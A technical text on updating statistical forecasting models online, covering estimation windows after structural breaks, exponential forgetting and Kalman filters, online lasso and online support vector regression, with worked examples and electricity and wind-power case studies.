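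The model's inputs also affect how much accuracy it loses after a sudden shift in level. *SynForecast* (2026) tested this on 300 artificial monthly series, forecasting each one with and without such a shift. An automatic exponential smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost little accuracy if the shift was at least six months old. A neural network that used only the last 18 months as input was almost unaffected by earlier shifts but forecast badly when a shift fell within those months. Fitting on a long history is less risky when the forecast starts from recent values.

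### Choosing a window when there has been a break

Even when the forecaster knows when a break happened, keeping observations from before it can improve the forecast. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations whose mean changes halfway through. An average of all 500 misses the new mean by half the jump, while an average of the last 250 is unbiased but has twice the noise variance. The longer window is therefore better if the jump is smaller than about 0.09 noise standard deviations. The paper's method compares the two averages and picks the shorter window if they differ by more than a threshold.

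Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, work out the same trade-off for regression. More old data should stay in the sample when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since the break, or when the data have become noisier. Their proofs assume that the regressors are unrelated to past and future errors, which rules out models that use yesterday's price to predict today's, so they study those models with simulations.

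Pesaran and colleagues let the weights take any values. For a single break, the best weights have one value before the break and a higher value after it. Suppose the mean jumps by one noise standard deviation after 90 of 100 observations. The best weights put 9% of the total on the 90 old observations and 91% on the ten new ones. The expected squared forecast error is then 1.09 times the noise variance, compared with 1.10 from the ten new observations alone and 1.82 from equal weights on all 100. Exponential forgetting with φ = 0.95 would still put about 60% of the weight on the old observations, giving an error of about 1.38.

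When a series has two breaks, the best weighting can even give the oldest data the most weight. If the mean was below today's level in the first period and above it in the second, the first period's data can cancel the bias from the second.

All of this assumes the forecaster knows the date and size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several practical methods, simulating each case 5,000 times. When a large break came after 75 of 100 observations, the standard test's estimate of the break date was observation 62 on average. Estimating the date still improved forecasts when the break was large. For some small breaks, ignoring the date and averaging the forecasts from many windows worked better. When there was no break, the expanding window was best, and the methods that searched or averaged over windows without estimating a date did 2% to 3% worse.

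One method estimated both the date and the size of the break and used them to calculate the best window. It generally did slightly worse than dropping the data before the estimated date. The theoretical gain from keeping some old data is often small, as in the comparison of 1.09 with 1.10, and errors in the estimated break can easily outweigh it.

Pesaran and colleagues therefore derive weights for a break whose date is unknown by averaging the best weights over all possible dates. In a sample of T observations, one that is k steps old gets a weight roughly proportional to log(T/k), which has no parameters to tune. They used the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) to forecast economic growth in nine countries from 1994 to 2009. Both these weights and exponential smoothing did much better than equal weights, while methods that relied on estimated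 break dates did poorly.

Logarithmic weights are less convenient for updating than exponential ones because they shrink at different rates for different ages, so the forecaster has to keep the data and refit. Step weights are easier because the forecaster can store one Gram matrix for each side of the break and combine them.

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) show in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* that when coefficients change smoothly over the sample, the best rolling window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the available history. The reasoning is similar to that for the drifting mean. A window of R observations has a lag proportional to R/T, so its squared bias is proportional to R²/T², while its noise variance is proportional to 1/R. Balancing the two makes R³ proportional to T². Eight times as much history therefore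 calls for a window four times as long, but the rule does not give the constant of proportionality.

To choose a window, they first test whether the coefficients have changed, and use all the data if the test finds no change. Otherwise they fit a regression in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time, which gives a less biased estimate of today's coefficients. They then pick the rolling window whose forecast is closest to that regression's forecast. On US data, the method improved forecasts of output growth more than forecasts of inflation, whose coefficients were more stable. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) extends the method to models that summarise many series in a few common factors. In its simulations, the selected windows reduced the root mean squared error by at least 28% relative to the full sample when coefficients changed,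 and made almost no difference when they were stable.

The best window also depends on the series. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that windows of 10 to 20 years worked well for monthly inflation. For the volatility of asset prices, every window from 250 to 1,000 observations did about as well as an expanding window. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing the window or the weights seems to exist. It also notes a danger of short windows, which contained no record of earlier turbulence in the financial crisis.

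### Forgetting in a simulation and in electricity prices

Hirsch and colleagues measured how φ affected their model, which predicts a whole distribution. They simulated 10,000 observations whose mean and variance depended on ten regressors, with coefficients that changed at random times, on average 1,000 steps apart. They tried no forgetting and values of 1 − φ from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻³, and averaged the results over ten runs.

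The best value on every score was 2⁻⁸, which gives a φ of 0.9961 and an effective sample of 256 by the sum rule or 511 by the variance rule. The best memory was between a quarter and a half of the average time between changes, depending on the rule. Faster forgetting made each update slower, because the estimates were less stable and the algorithm needed more iterations to converge.

They then varied φ in their back-test on German electricity prices, using a lasso penalty and three kinds of distribution. The table compares no forgetting with φ = 1 − 1/365, which gives an effective sample of one year by the sum rule.

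| Distribution | CRPS, no forgetting | CRPS, one year | Coverage of 80% intervals, no forgetting | Coverage, one year | Minutes, no forgetting | Minutes, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.898 | 2.865 | 78.8% | 74.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Student-t | 2.893 | 2.821 | 77.6% | 73.7% | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Johnson's S_U | 2.855 | 2.859 | 71.6% | 72.9% | 5.4 | 13.3 |

The Student-t distribution allows more extreme prices than the normal, and Johnson's S_U can also be lopsided. One-year forgetting improved CRPS by 2.5% for the Student-t model and 1.1% for the normal model, but made the S_U model very slightly worse. Milder forgetting also helped the Student-t model, whose CRPS was 2.831 with an effective sample of two years.

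For the Student-t model, the choice of weights mattered more than the choice between updating and refitting. Daily refits on an expanding window scored 2.863. Updating was 0.030 worse than that without forgetting and 0.042 better with one-year forgetting. The refits gave old data full weight, so this improvement doesn't show that updating beats refitting. The study didn't include a refit with one-year forgetting, which might have done better still.

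Forgetting made the prediction intervals of the normal and Student-t models too narrow. Their 80% intervals covered slightly too few outcomes without forgetting, and only about 74% with one-year forgetting. A likely cause, which Hirsch and colleagues warn about, is that the coefficients for the expected price adapt too quickly and follow the noise. The remaining errors then look small, and the model underestimates the variance. Hirsch and colleagues' method allows a different φ for each part of the distribution, so a forecaster can give the equation for the expected price a longer memory.

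The test period ran from June 2019 to December 2020, which included the first pandemic lockdowns, when old data were probably less useful than usual. In a calmer period, it might be better to let old observations lose weight more slowly.

### When the inputs carry little information

With forgetting, the entries of P (the inverse of the Gram matrix) keep growing for any coefficient that gets no new information, such as the one on the holiday indicator in the previous section. Engineers call this covariance wind-up, or estimator wind-up.

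Persistent excitation prevents this. It means that every stretch of data of some fixed length contains information about all the coefficients. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) notes that the stability of exponential forgetting is hard to guarantee without persistent excitation.

Wind-up can happen even if no regressor stays at zero. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* gives an example with two regressors, the current and previous values of an input signal. The signal varies for 2,500 steps and then stays at 1. Both regressors then equal 1, so the new data determine the sum of the two coefficients but contain no information about their difference. With φ = 0.9, the stored information about the difference halves about every seven steps, and after 100 steps the matching part of P has grown more than 37,000-fold.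 Forecasts stay accurate while the signal is constant because they depend only on the sum, so forecast errors don't reveal the wind-up.

A φ closer to 1 slows wind-up but also slows adaptation. The same tutorial describes recursive least squares as extremely sensitive to φ, and says that users typically find a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. Variable-rate forgetting varies φ over time, so the forecaster can forget quickly after a change and hardly at all in quiet periods, but it still applies the same φ to every coefficient.

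Directional forgetting keeps old information until new data replace it. Here it would discount old information about the sum of the two coefficients and keep old information about their difference. But the estimate of the difference may be out of date when the signal starts moving again, and P will understate the uncertainty in that estimate. A constant ridge penalty also limits the growth of P, but it pulls poorly measured coefficients towards zero.

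### Forgetting as a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter replaces the forgetting factor with an explicit model of how the coefficients change. It assumes that

y_t = x_tᵀβ_t + ε_t, β_{t+1} = β_t + η_t,

where ε is noise in the data and η is a random change in the coefficients. The covariance matrix of η, divided by the variance of ε, is Q. At each step the filter adds Q to P, because the coefficients may have moved since the last observation, and then applies the ordinary least-squares update. With Q = 0 it is recursive least squares without forgetting.

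Exponential forgetting is the special case

Q = (1/φ − 1)P,

since adding this to P is the same as dividing P by φ. The formula also explains wind-up. It treats the most uncertain coefficients as the ones that change fastest, which makes them more uncertain still, so P grows exponentially when no information arrives. With a fixed Q the growth is only linear. In the holiday example, where forgetting made P 39 times larger in a year, a Kalman filter that started with the same daily increase and kept it fixed would make it less than five times larger.

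The filter can also use a different rate of change for each coefficient, so the intercept can adapt quickly while the effect of temperature stays almost fixed, but the forecaster then has to choose many numbers instead of one. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) considered 31 possible values for each of ten diagonal entries of Q, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. The search changed one entry at a time, kept whichever change most improved the fit, and needed fewer than 10,000 trials.

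Obst and colleagues' application shows why a constant rate of forgetting can work poorly when conditions change suddenly. The French electricity company EDF forecasts demand with additive models, whose average error is usually around 1% but was around 5% in the first weeks of the March 2020 lockdown. Refitting all the models' curves on a few days of lockdown data was unrealistic, so Obst and colleagues froze the shape of each curve and adapted only a multiplier for it. That left ten coefficients to update for each half hour of the day.

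They estimated the multipliers with both exponential forgetting and a Kalman filter. They chose the forgetting factor on the last year of training data, which ended in August 2019, so it suited normal times. For the filter, they made Q very large once, at the start of the lockdown, then returned it to its usual value. This let the multipliers change freely for one step without making them noisy in the following months.

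Obst and colleagues used adaptive methods of this kind to bring accuracy close to its pre-pandemic level. They used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would be somewhat larger. They also knew the date of the break from the news, whereas a forecaster who has to detect a break from the data will react later and sometimes to a false alarm.

### Combining several memories

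A forecaster who can't tell which memory length is best can run models with several lengths and average their forecasts. Obst and colleagues found that combining their adaptive models reduced errors further. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* suggests averaging over forgetting factors between 0.96 and 0.99, which have effective samples of 49 to 199 observations by the variance rule. Those samples would be too small for a daily electricity model with 50 coefficients. Effective samples of six months, one year, two years and four years, with φ from about 0.989 to 0.9986, would make more sense.

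Updating makes it practical to run several models that discount old observations at different rates and average their forecasts. With 50 regressors, updating four such models takes less than 1% of the arithmetic of one refit on a window of 1,000 observations. Equal weights on the forecasts are a sensible start. The forecaster can also weight each model by its recent accuracy, but a short evaluation period makes those weights noisy, and a long one makes them slow to respond to a break.

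## Updating a lasso regression by online coordinate descent

Recursive least squares keeps every regressor in the model, including those that add only noise. The lasso can drop them, because it penalises the size of the coefficients in a way that sets some of them to exactly zero. It chooses the β that minimises

½ Σ w (y − xᵀβ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|,

where w is the weight on each observation and λ is the penalty. No short formula updates the solution. An iterative method, online coordinate descent, can find it from G and h alone, so the forecaster still doesn't need the old data.

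### Why there is no updating formula

Minimising a sum of squares over J coefficients means solving J linear equations, each setting the derivative with respect to one coefficient to zero. The lasso adds the derivative of λ|βⱼ| to the equation for βⱼ. This derivative is λ when βⱼ is positive, −λ when it is negative and undefined at zero, so the forecaster can't write the equations down without knowing which coefficients are zero and what signs the others have. Because each coefficient can be positive, negative or zero, 50 regressors give 3⁵⁰ possible combinations.

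Once the forecaster knows the pattern, the rest is easy, as Garrigues and El Ghaoui (2008) point out in *An Homotopy Algorithm for the Lasso with Online Observations*. If A is the set of regressors with nonzero coefficients (the active set) and s holds their signs, then

β_A = G_A⁻¹ (h_A − λs),

where G_A and h_A are the parts of G and h that belong to those regressors. A new observation can change the pattern, and the formula then applies to a different set of regressors.

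Multiplying out the square shows that the data still enter only through G and h. Apart from a constant, the lasso minimises

½ βᵀGβ − hᵀβ + λ Σ |βⱼ|.

### One coefficient at a time

Coordinate descent minimises this expression over a single coefficient while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next. For coefficient j, let

c = hⱼ − Σ Gⱼᵢβᵢ, summing over every i except j.

This measures how strongly regressor j is related to what the other regressors leave unexplained. The best value of the coefficient is then

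βⱼ = S(c, λ) / Gⱼⱼ, where S(c, λ) = sign(c) · max(|c| − λ, 0).

S is the soft-thresholding function, which moves c towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. A regressor with |c| below λ therefore drops out of the model. Each sweep updates all J coefficients once, and the sweeps continue until the coefficients stop changing.

The batch version computes c from every row of data at every step. Hirsch and colleagues show how to compute it from G and h instead. They also cover the elastic net, which combines the lasso with a ridge penalty and only requires adding the ridge strength to the denominator Gⱼⱼ. If a coefficient has to stay within bounds, the program clips it to those bounds after each step.

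Values of λ from different programs are often not comparable. Hirsch and colleagues print the objective without the ½ in front of the sum of squares, although their update assumes it. Without the ½, the threshold would be λ/2. Some programs also divide the sum of squares by the number of observations, which changes λ by that factor.

### A full update

In Hirsch and colleagues' algorithm, each new observation leads to four steps:

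1. Multiply G and h by the forgetting factor φ, then add w x xᵀ to G and w x y to h.
2. Find the largest |hⱼ|. This is λ_max, the smallest penalty that sets every coefficient to zero. Build a grid of penalties from λ_max down to a thousandth of it, in equal ratios.
3. For each penalty, start from the previous coefficients at the same place on the grid and sweep until they converge.
4. Choose one of the penalties and forecast with its coefficients.

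The penalty treats all coefficients alike, so the forecaster should first put the regressors on a common scale. If the regressors include a constant, G contains the sums needed to compute each regressor's mean and variance, so the forecaster can rescale G and h without the old data. The constant normally goes unpenalised.

Suppose a model has two regressors and no constant, with λ = 2, and the stored sums are

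G = [4 2; 2 4], h = (6, 3),

where the semicolon separates the rows of G. The lasso coefficients are 1 and 0. For the second regressor, c is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, which is below the penalty. The next observation has x = (1, 2) and y = 3, while the model forecasts 1. Without forgetting, the new sums are

G = [5 4; 4 8], h = (9, 9).

The first coefficient becomes (9 − 4 × 0 − 2)/5 = 1.4. For the second, c is now 9 − 4 × 1.4 = 3.4, so the regressor enters the model with a coefficient of (3.4 − 2)/8 = 0.175. Further sweeps adjust both.

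| | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0 |
| After one sweep | 1.400 | 0.175 |
| After two sweeps | 1.260 | 0.245 |
| After three sweeps | 1.204 | 0.273 |
| At convergence | 1.167 | 0.292 |
| Least squares, for comparison | 1.500 | 0.375 |

The new observation also raises λ_max from 6 to 9. A forecaster who keeps the same place on the grid, a third of λ_max, would now use a penalty of 3 and get coefficients of 1 and 0.25. A relative penalty helps when the scale of the data changes. If prices double while the regressors stay the same, h doubles, and a fixed λ would remove fewer regressors than before.

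### When the update equals a refit

The update computes the same G and h as a refit, and the objective depends on the data only through them. The two therefore reach the same minimum, with or without forgetting, if they use the same observation weights and penalty and both converge. The update is also exact for a rolling window if the forecaster stores the window and subtracts the departing row's contribution from G and h. Unlike downdating an inverse, this subtraction has no denominator that can approach zero. If there are more regressors than observations, several coefficient vectors may fit equally well, and the update and the refit can then settle on different ones.

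Updating is no longer equivalent to refitting when the weights depend on the model's own estimates, as in models of a whole distribution. A small difference appears even in the simplest lasso model in Hirsch and colleagues' electricity study, which uses a normal distribution with constant variance. Its MAE was 4.345 with daily refits and 4.355 with updates. The difference probably arises because an update leaves old weights unchanged.

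Convergence can be slow when regressors are strongly correlated. With two active regressors, each sweep multiplies the remaining error by G₁₂²/(G₁₁G₂₂), which is 0.4 in the example. For two standardised regressors with a correlation of 0.99, such as yesterday's prices in neighbouring hours, the factor is 0.98, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 230 sweeps. A program that stops when the coefficients barely change may stop well short of the solution. Adding a small ridge penalty speeds up convergence but also changes the solution.

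Stopping after one sweep makes the update approximate. If the next input were (1, 0), the forecast in the example would be 1.40 instead of 1.17. This error is less serious than one from outdated weights, because G and h are still correct and the forecaster can remove it by running more sweeps at any later step.

Some methods require even less computation per observation. Angelosante, Bazerque and Giannakis (2010) developed an online coordinate descent method in *Online adaptive estimation of sparse signals*. The version tested by Yang, Pesavento and colleagues in *An Online Parallel Algorithm for Recursive Estimation of Sparse Signals* updates only one coefficient per observation. Yang and colleagues compared it with a version that updates every coefficient in turn at each observation, and with their own method, which computes new values for all the coefficients at once and then moves part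 of the way towards them. The true model had 100 or 500 regressors, a tenth of them relevant.

With 100 regressors, changing one coefficient at a time needed many more observations than the full sweep or the parallel method. With 500, it did not converge within 1,000 observations, which is unsurprising because each coefficient had changed at most twice. The full sweep did slightly better than the parallel method, which came within 1% of the lowest possible objective in fewer than 200 observations. In a further test with drifting true coefficients and φ = 0.9, the parallel method's estimation error was almost the same as that of an exact lasso solved at every step. When coefficients drift and forgetting is fast, noise and lag probably affect the error far more than the last few sweeps do.

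### What an update costs

Adding an observation to G takes J² multiplications. Computing c for one coefficient takes about J, so a sweep takes about J². With L penalties and s sweeps for each, an update takes roughly (1 + sL)J² multiplications. A refit takes roughly (D + sL)J², because it rebuilds G from the D rows in the window. The table assumes two sweeps per penalty, with J = 50 and D = 1,000.

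| | Full refit | Update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty | 2.5 million | 7,500 | 334 |
| Grid of 100 penalties | 3.0 million | 502,500 | 6 |

Searching the penalty grid takes the same time whether the forecaster updated the Gram matrix G or recomputed it, so the search removes most of the speed advantage of updating. Trying only a few penalties near the last choice would restore much of that advantage. Programs can also save time by sweeping mainly over the active set, the regressors with nonzero coefficients. If 10 of the 50 coefficients are nonzero, a sweep over the active set takes 100 multiplications instead of 2,500, though an occasional full sweep is needed to check whether any other regressor should enter.

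With J regressors and L penalties, the forecaster stores J² numbers for G, J for h and LJ for the coefficients. That makes 7,550 numbers when J is 50 and L is 100.

In the electricity back-test, the constant-variance lasso took 10.3 minutes with daily refits and 0.8 minutes with updates. Each refit took about 48 milliseconds and each update under 4, so updating was about 13 times faster. Updating the same model by recursive least squares took 0.5 minutes, so selecting regressors added little time.

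Hirsch and colleagues give the complexity per iteration as O(JN²) for recursive least squares and O(JN) for online coordinate descent, where N is the number of observations. Neither can be right for an update, because an update doesn't use the old rows. O(JN) is the usual complexity of a batch sweep through the data, and O(JN²) looks like the complexity of building a Gram matrix, O(NJ²), with J and N swapped. Both methods take on the order of J² operations per observation. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who count about 4J² multiplications for their parallel method and describe that as the same complexity as recursive least squares.

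The two methods' measured times are closer than their stated orders of complexity suggest. Hirsch and colleagues timed both on simulated data with between 4 and 256 regressors, using 2,000 observations for the initial fit and 8,000 for updates. The times hardly differed up to 64 regressors, and above that coordinate descent was faster. Almost all the simulated coefficients were nonzero, so dropping regressors can't explain the result. Coordinate descent may have been fast because a new observation barely changes the solution after thousands of others, so a warm start needs only a sweep or two. The crossover at 64 may well depend on their software and the kind of model, which estimated a variance as well as a mean. The smallest model had the slowest initial fit, possibly because their package compiles its code on first use.

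### From signal processing to wind farms

The method began in signal processing, where engineers want to recover a signal with few nonzero elements from measurements that arrive one by one. Angelosante and Giannakis (2009), in *RLS-weighted Lasso for adaptive estimation of sparse signals*, found that the recursive lasso can either correctly identify which elements are nonzero or estimate their values consistently, but not both. A penalty strong enough to remove every irrelevant regressor also shrinks the relevant ones too much.

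Their remedy was to run recursive least squares alongside the lasso and use its estimates to weight the penalty. In the later paper with Bazerque, as Yang and colleagues describe it, a coefficient with a small least-squares estimate gets the full penalty, which falls as the estimate grows and reaches zero for large estimates. The forecaster has to run a second updating method, and the least-squares estimates can be poor when there are many correlated regressors.

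*Online adaptive lasso estimation in vector autoregressive models for high dimensional wind power forecasting* (Messner and Pinson, 2019) applies the approach to forecasts of wind power up to a few hours ahead. Its vector autoregression predicts each wind farm's output from recent output at all the farms, so a change at one site can improve the forecast for another. The number of coefficients grows quickly as farms are added. With 22 farms and three past values from each, every farm's equation has 66 regressors and the whole model has 1,452 coefficients, many of which the lasso sets to zero. Because all the equations have the same regressors, they can share one 66 × 66 Gram matrix, and each farm needs only its own h.

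Relationships between farms change with the seasons and when a farm's set-up changes, so Messner and Pinson combined the lasso with exponential forgetting. In two case studies, this gave clearly better forecasts than either a lasso vector autoregression that did not adapt or a separate autoregression for each farm. The first comparison shows that adapting to change helps, but it does not show that online updating forecasts better than refitting with the same weights.

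The accompanying R package, *onlineVAR*, includes a small demonstration with data from 22 wind farms in south-eastern Australia. It uses one past value per farm and φ = 0.99, and forecasts one step ahead. The lasso's average RMSE was 0.0391, compared with 0.0404 for persistence, which predicts that each farm's output will not change. The 3% difference is only a rough guide, since the code scores persistence from step 1,001 onwards and the lasso from about step 100.

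A joint model also needs data from every farm, and competing owners may not want to share theirs. In *Online distributed learning in wind power forecasting*, Sommer, Pinson and colleagues identify this as a possible barrier to using such models in practice.

### Choosing the penalty as data arrive

Cross-validation, a common way to choose λ, fits the model with part of the data left out and measures its errors on that part. This is awkward if the forecaster has discarded the data, though not impossible. With ten parts, the forecaster can store a separate G, h and weighted sum of squared outcomes for each, and subtract one part's sums from the total to get the sums for the other nine. The squared error on the omitted part is then

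Σ w y² − 2hᵀβ + βᵀGβ,

computed from that part's own sums. But every update now needs ten grid searches. With 50 regressors and 100 penalties, that is about 5 million multiplications, more than an ordinary refit. Random parts are also a poor test for time series, because neighbouring observations resemble each other.

Hirsch and colleagues use information criteria instead, which need only one search. For a regression with normal errors, the forecaster picks the penalty that minimises

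Ñ log(RSS/Ñ) + aP,

where RSS is the weighted sum of squared errors, P is the number of nonzero coefficients and a is the charge for each one. The charge is 2 for Akaike's criterion (AIC) and log Ñ for the Bayesian criterion (BIC). The forecaster can compute RSS with the formula above from the sums for the whole sample. The effective sample size Ñ is the sum of the forgetting weights,

Ñ = (1 − φᴺ)/(1 − φ).

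Forgetting makes the criterion stricter. With 2,000 equally weighted days, BIC keeps an extra regressor if it reduces RSS by about 0.4%. With φ = 1 − 1/365, the effective sample is about 365 days, and the regressor must reduce RSS by 1.6%. This is reasonable because noise is easier to mistake for a real effect in a smaller sample.

The formula for Ñ is worth checking before programming this from the paper. Hirsch and colleagues print it with γ in place of φ, but everywhere else in the paper γ is the share forgotten at each step. With γ = 1/365, the printed formula gives an effective sample of about one observation, so BIC barely penalizes extra regressors.

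The *onlineVAR* package selects the penalty with the smallest weighted mean squared error. Such a comparison can use out-of-sample forecasts, because the model for each penalty can predict the next observation before being updated with it. The comparison then measures forecasting performance directly and requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors. The errors need some history to become informative, and by default the package waits 1/(1 − φ) steps, or 100 steps when φ is 0.99.

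Garrigues and El Ghaoui avoid the grid altogether and adjust a single penalty after each forecast. They calculate whether a slightly larger λ would have made the latest squared error larger or smaller, then move λ a little in the better direction:

log λ_new = log λ − η · ∂(squared error)/∂(log λ),

where η sets the size of the step. In the two-regressor example, the model forecast 1 and the outcome was 3. A larger penalty would have lowered the forecast further, so the penalty should fall. The derivative is 2, and with η = 0.01 the penalty goes from 2 to 1.96. The explicit version of the rule in their paper leaves out a factor of λ, so a value of η that works with one version may not suit the other.

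The paper tests the rule on simulated data with 100 regressors, 25 of them relevant. In the example it shows, λ settled close to the value that separate training and test sets of 250 observations each would have selected. The paper does not prove that λ always converges. Each adjustment depends on one noisy error, so choosing η involves the same trade-off between noise and lag as choosing the forgetting factor.

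### Following the solution as an observation enters

Garrigues and El Ghaoui's main contribution is a different way to update the coefficients, a homotopy method that gradually raises the new observation's weight from zero to one and follows the exact solution along the way. While the active set and the signs stay the same, the closed formula for β_A gives the coefficients. The method calculates the weight at which the active set next changes, because a coefficient reaches zero or an inactive regressor reaches the threshold. It then revises the set and continues from there.

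In the two-regressor example, only the first regressor is active at the start. The second enters when the new observation has 4/11, or 36%, of its full weight. By then β₁ has risen from 1 to 1.167. As the remaining weight is added, only β₂ changes, growing from 0 to 0.292. The method reaches the converged answer after one change in the active set, without sweeps or a stopping rule.

With k changes of pattern and d active regressors, the calculation takes on the order of kd² operations, compared with J² for recursive least squares. Garrigues and El Ghaoui conclude that updating a lasso can be faster than updating a regression without a penalty if the solution is sparse and the pattern changes little. Their count leaves out adding the observation to G and checking the inactive regressors at every change, which takes about Jd multiplications each time.

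In simulations with 100 regressors, 25 of them relevant, each update typically involved fewer than five changes once 100 observations had arrived. The method was consistently faster than warm-started coordinate descent and Lars, an algorithm that solves the lasso by starting from a very large penalty and lowering it. Coordinate descent needed many sweeps when there were fewer observations than regressors, and Garrigues and El Ghaoui found it hard to set a reliable stopping rule. They wrote all three programs in Python, which runs the many small steps of coordinate descent slowly unless they are compiled, so the ranking could change with compiled code.

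Homotopy also suits a rolling window, because lowering the oldest observation's weight from one to zero removes it exactly. Forgetting is simple too, because multiplying G and h by φ has the same effect on the coefficients as raising the penalty from λ to λ/φ, and homotopy can already follow the solution as the penalty changes. The method's main limitation is that it follows one penalty at a time. A forecaster who compares 100 penalties at every step has to follow 100 solutions or trace the whole range of penalties again, so coordinate descent on a grid is usually more convenient. Homotopy is the better choice for a single penalty and strongly correlated regressors.

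## Updating a support vector regression

The lasso drops regressors that add little, while support vector regression bases its forecasts only on the past observations that the fitted function misses by at least a chosen margin. It can also follow curved relationships. An exact update exists, but the forecaster has to keep the data in the window because no running totals like G and h can replace them.

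### The tube, the penalty and the kernel

The forecaster picks a tolerance ε, which puts a tube around the fitted function f, reaching ε above it and ε below. An outcome inside the tube costs nothing. An outcome outside costs C for every unit by which it lies beyond the edge. If the forecast is 60 euros and ε is 5, an outcome of 57 costs nothing and an outcome of 68 costs 3C. The fit minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(|y − f(x)| − ε, 0),

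where w holds the slopes of the function, so the first term keeps f flat. C works in the opposite direction to the lasso's λ, because a larger C means less shrinkage. Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, survey the method and the algorithms that fit it.

Curves come from the kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two sets of inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−g‖x − x′‖²). With g = 1 it equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 for inputs a distance of 1 apart and 0.02 at a distance of 2. The forecast is then

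f(x) = Σ θᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

so each past observation (or sample) has its own coefficient θᵢ, and the samples whose inputs most resemble today's count most. The coefficients add up to zero, and none can exceed C in size.

### Which samples shape the fit

In *Accurate On-line Support Vector Regression*, Ma, Theiler and Perkins (2003) developed an exact update by extending Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method for classification. The update relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any best fit must satisfy. For support vector regression, these conditions link each sample's coefficient to its position relative to the tube. Let h be the forecast minus the outcome.

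| Where the outcome lies | h | Coefficient θ |
|---|---|---|
| Above the tube | below −ε | C |
| On the upper edge | −ε | between 0 and C |
| Inside the tube | between −ε and ε | 0 |
| On the lower edge | ε | between −C and 0 |
| Below the tube | above ε | −C |

A refit without the samples inside the tube would give the same forecast function. The remaining samples are the support vectors. A sample outside the tube has the same coefficient however far out it lies, so a price spike of 1,000 euros affects the fit no more than an outcome just beyond the edge. Only samples on the edge can have intermediate coefficients, and the update works by adjusting these coefficients.

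### Adding a sample

A new sample starts with a coefficient of zero. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. Forecast the new outcome. If it falls inside the tube, zero is already the right coefficient and the update is finished.
2. Otherwise raise the new coefficient θ_c if the outcome lies above the tube, or lower it if the outcome lies below. At the same time, adjust b and the edge samples' coefficients so that every edge sample stays exactly on its edge and the coefficients still add up to zero.
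3. Stop when a sample is about to change groups. An edge sample's coefficient may reach zero, which moves it inside the tube, or reach C or −C, which moves it outside. A sample from inside or outside may arrive at the edge.
4. Regroup that sample and return to step 2. The update ends when the new sample reaches the edge of the tube or its coefficient reaches C or −C.

Step 2 takes one set of linear equations. If the subscript S stands for the edge samples, the changes satisfy

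[0 1ᵀ; 1 K_SS] [Δb; Δθ_S] = −[1; K_Sc] Δθ_c.

The changes are proportional to Δθ_c, so the program can calculate exactly how far it can move θ_c before a sample changes group. It stores the inverse of the matrix on the left and updates it with a rank-one formula whenever a sample joins or leaves the edge. Garrigues and El Ghaoui's homotopy method for the lasso also follows its solution in steps, each ending when a coefficient becomes zero or nonzero.

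When no sample lies on the edge, no coefficient can compensate for a change in θ_c, so the algorithm changes only b, moving the whole function up or down until a sample touches the edge. *Incremental and Decremental SVM for Regression* (Gâlmeanu, Sasu and Andonie, 2016) explains this case in detail, along with a safeguard against samples that cross an edge and immediately cross back. It is a useful companion to the 2003 account when writing code, because the 2003 pseudocode contains an error. For samples off the edge, it divides by β, which is defined only for edge samples, instead of the γ that the derivation requires.

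### Dropping the oldest sample

To remove a sample that lies inside the tube, the program simply deletes it. For any other sample, it runs the same procedure as before, this time moving the sample's coefficient gradually to zero while the remaining samples continue to satisfy their conditions, and then deletes the sample.

A straight-line model illustrates the two steps of a rolling update, adding a new sample and dropping the oldest. Let K(x, x′) = xx′, ε = 0.5 and C = 2, and start with the samples (0, 0) and (2, 3). The flattest line within 0.5 of both outcomes is 0.5 + x. The next sample, (3, 5), lies 1.5 above the line and so 1 above the tube. The forecaster adds it and then drops (0, 0).

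| Stage | θ of (0, 0) | θ of (2, 3) | θ of (3, 5) | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.500 | 0.500 | – | 0.5 + x |
| Adding: (2, 3) leaves the upper edge | −0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 + x |
| Adding: (3, 5) reaches the upper edge | −0.444 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.5 + 1.333x |
| Dropping: (2, 3) reaches the lower edge | −0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.5 + x |
| Dropping: the coefficient of (0, 0) reaches zero | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 + x |

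In the first stage, the coefficients change but the line does not, because two edge samples determine a straight line. The line can tilt only after (2, 3) leaves the edge. A refit on (2, 3) and (3, 5) alone also gives 1.5 + x, the flattest line within 0.5 of both.

### Why the result equals a refit

The fit minimises a convex function, so any solution that meets the KKT conditions is a best fit, however it was reached. The update ends with every sample in the window meeting these conditions, and a batch solver searches for the same solution. With a Gaussian kernel and no repeated inputs, only one set of coefficients meets the conditions. However, b can take a range of values when no sample lies on the edge, so the updated and refitted forecasts may then differ by a constant.

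The updated model matches a full refit only if both use the same C, ε, kernel and data scaling. El Mahtout and Ziel standardise their variables in each training window with that window's mean and standard deviation. Doing so here would change every kernel value at every step, which would rule out an exact update. To avoid this, the forecaster can fix the scaling at the start and change it only at a refit.

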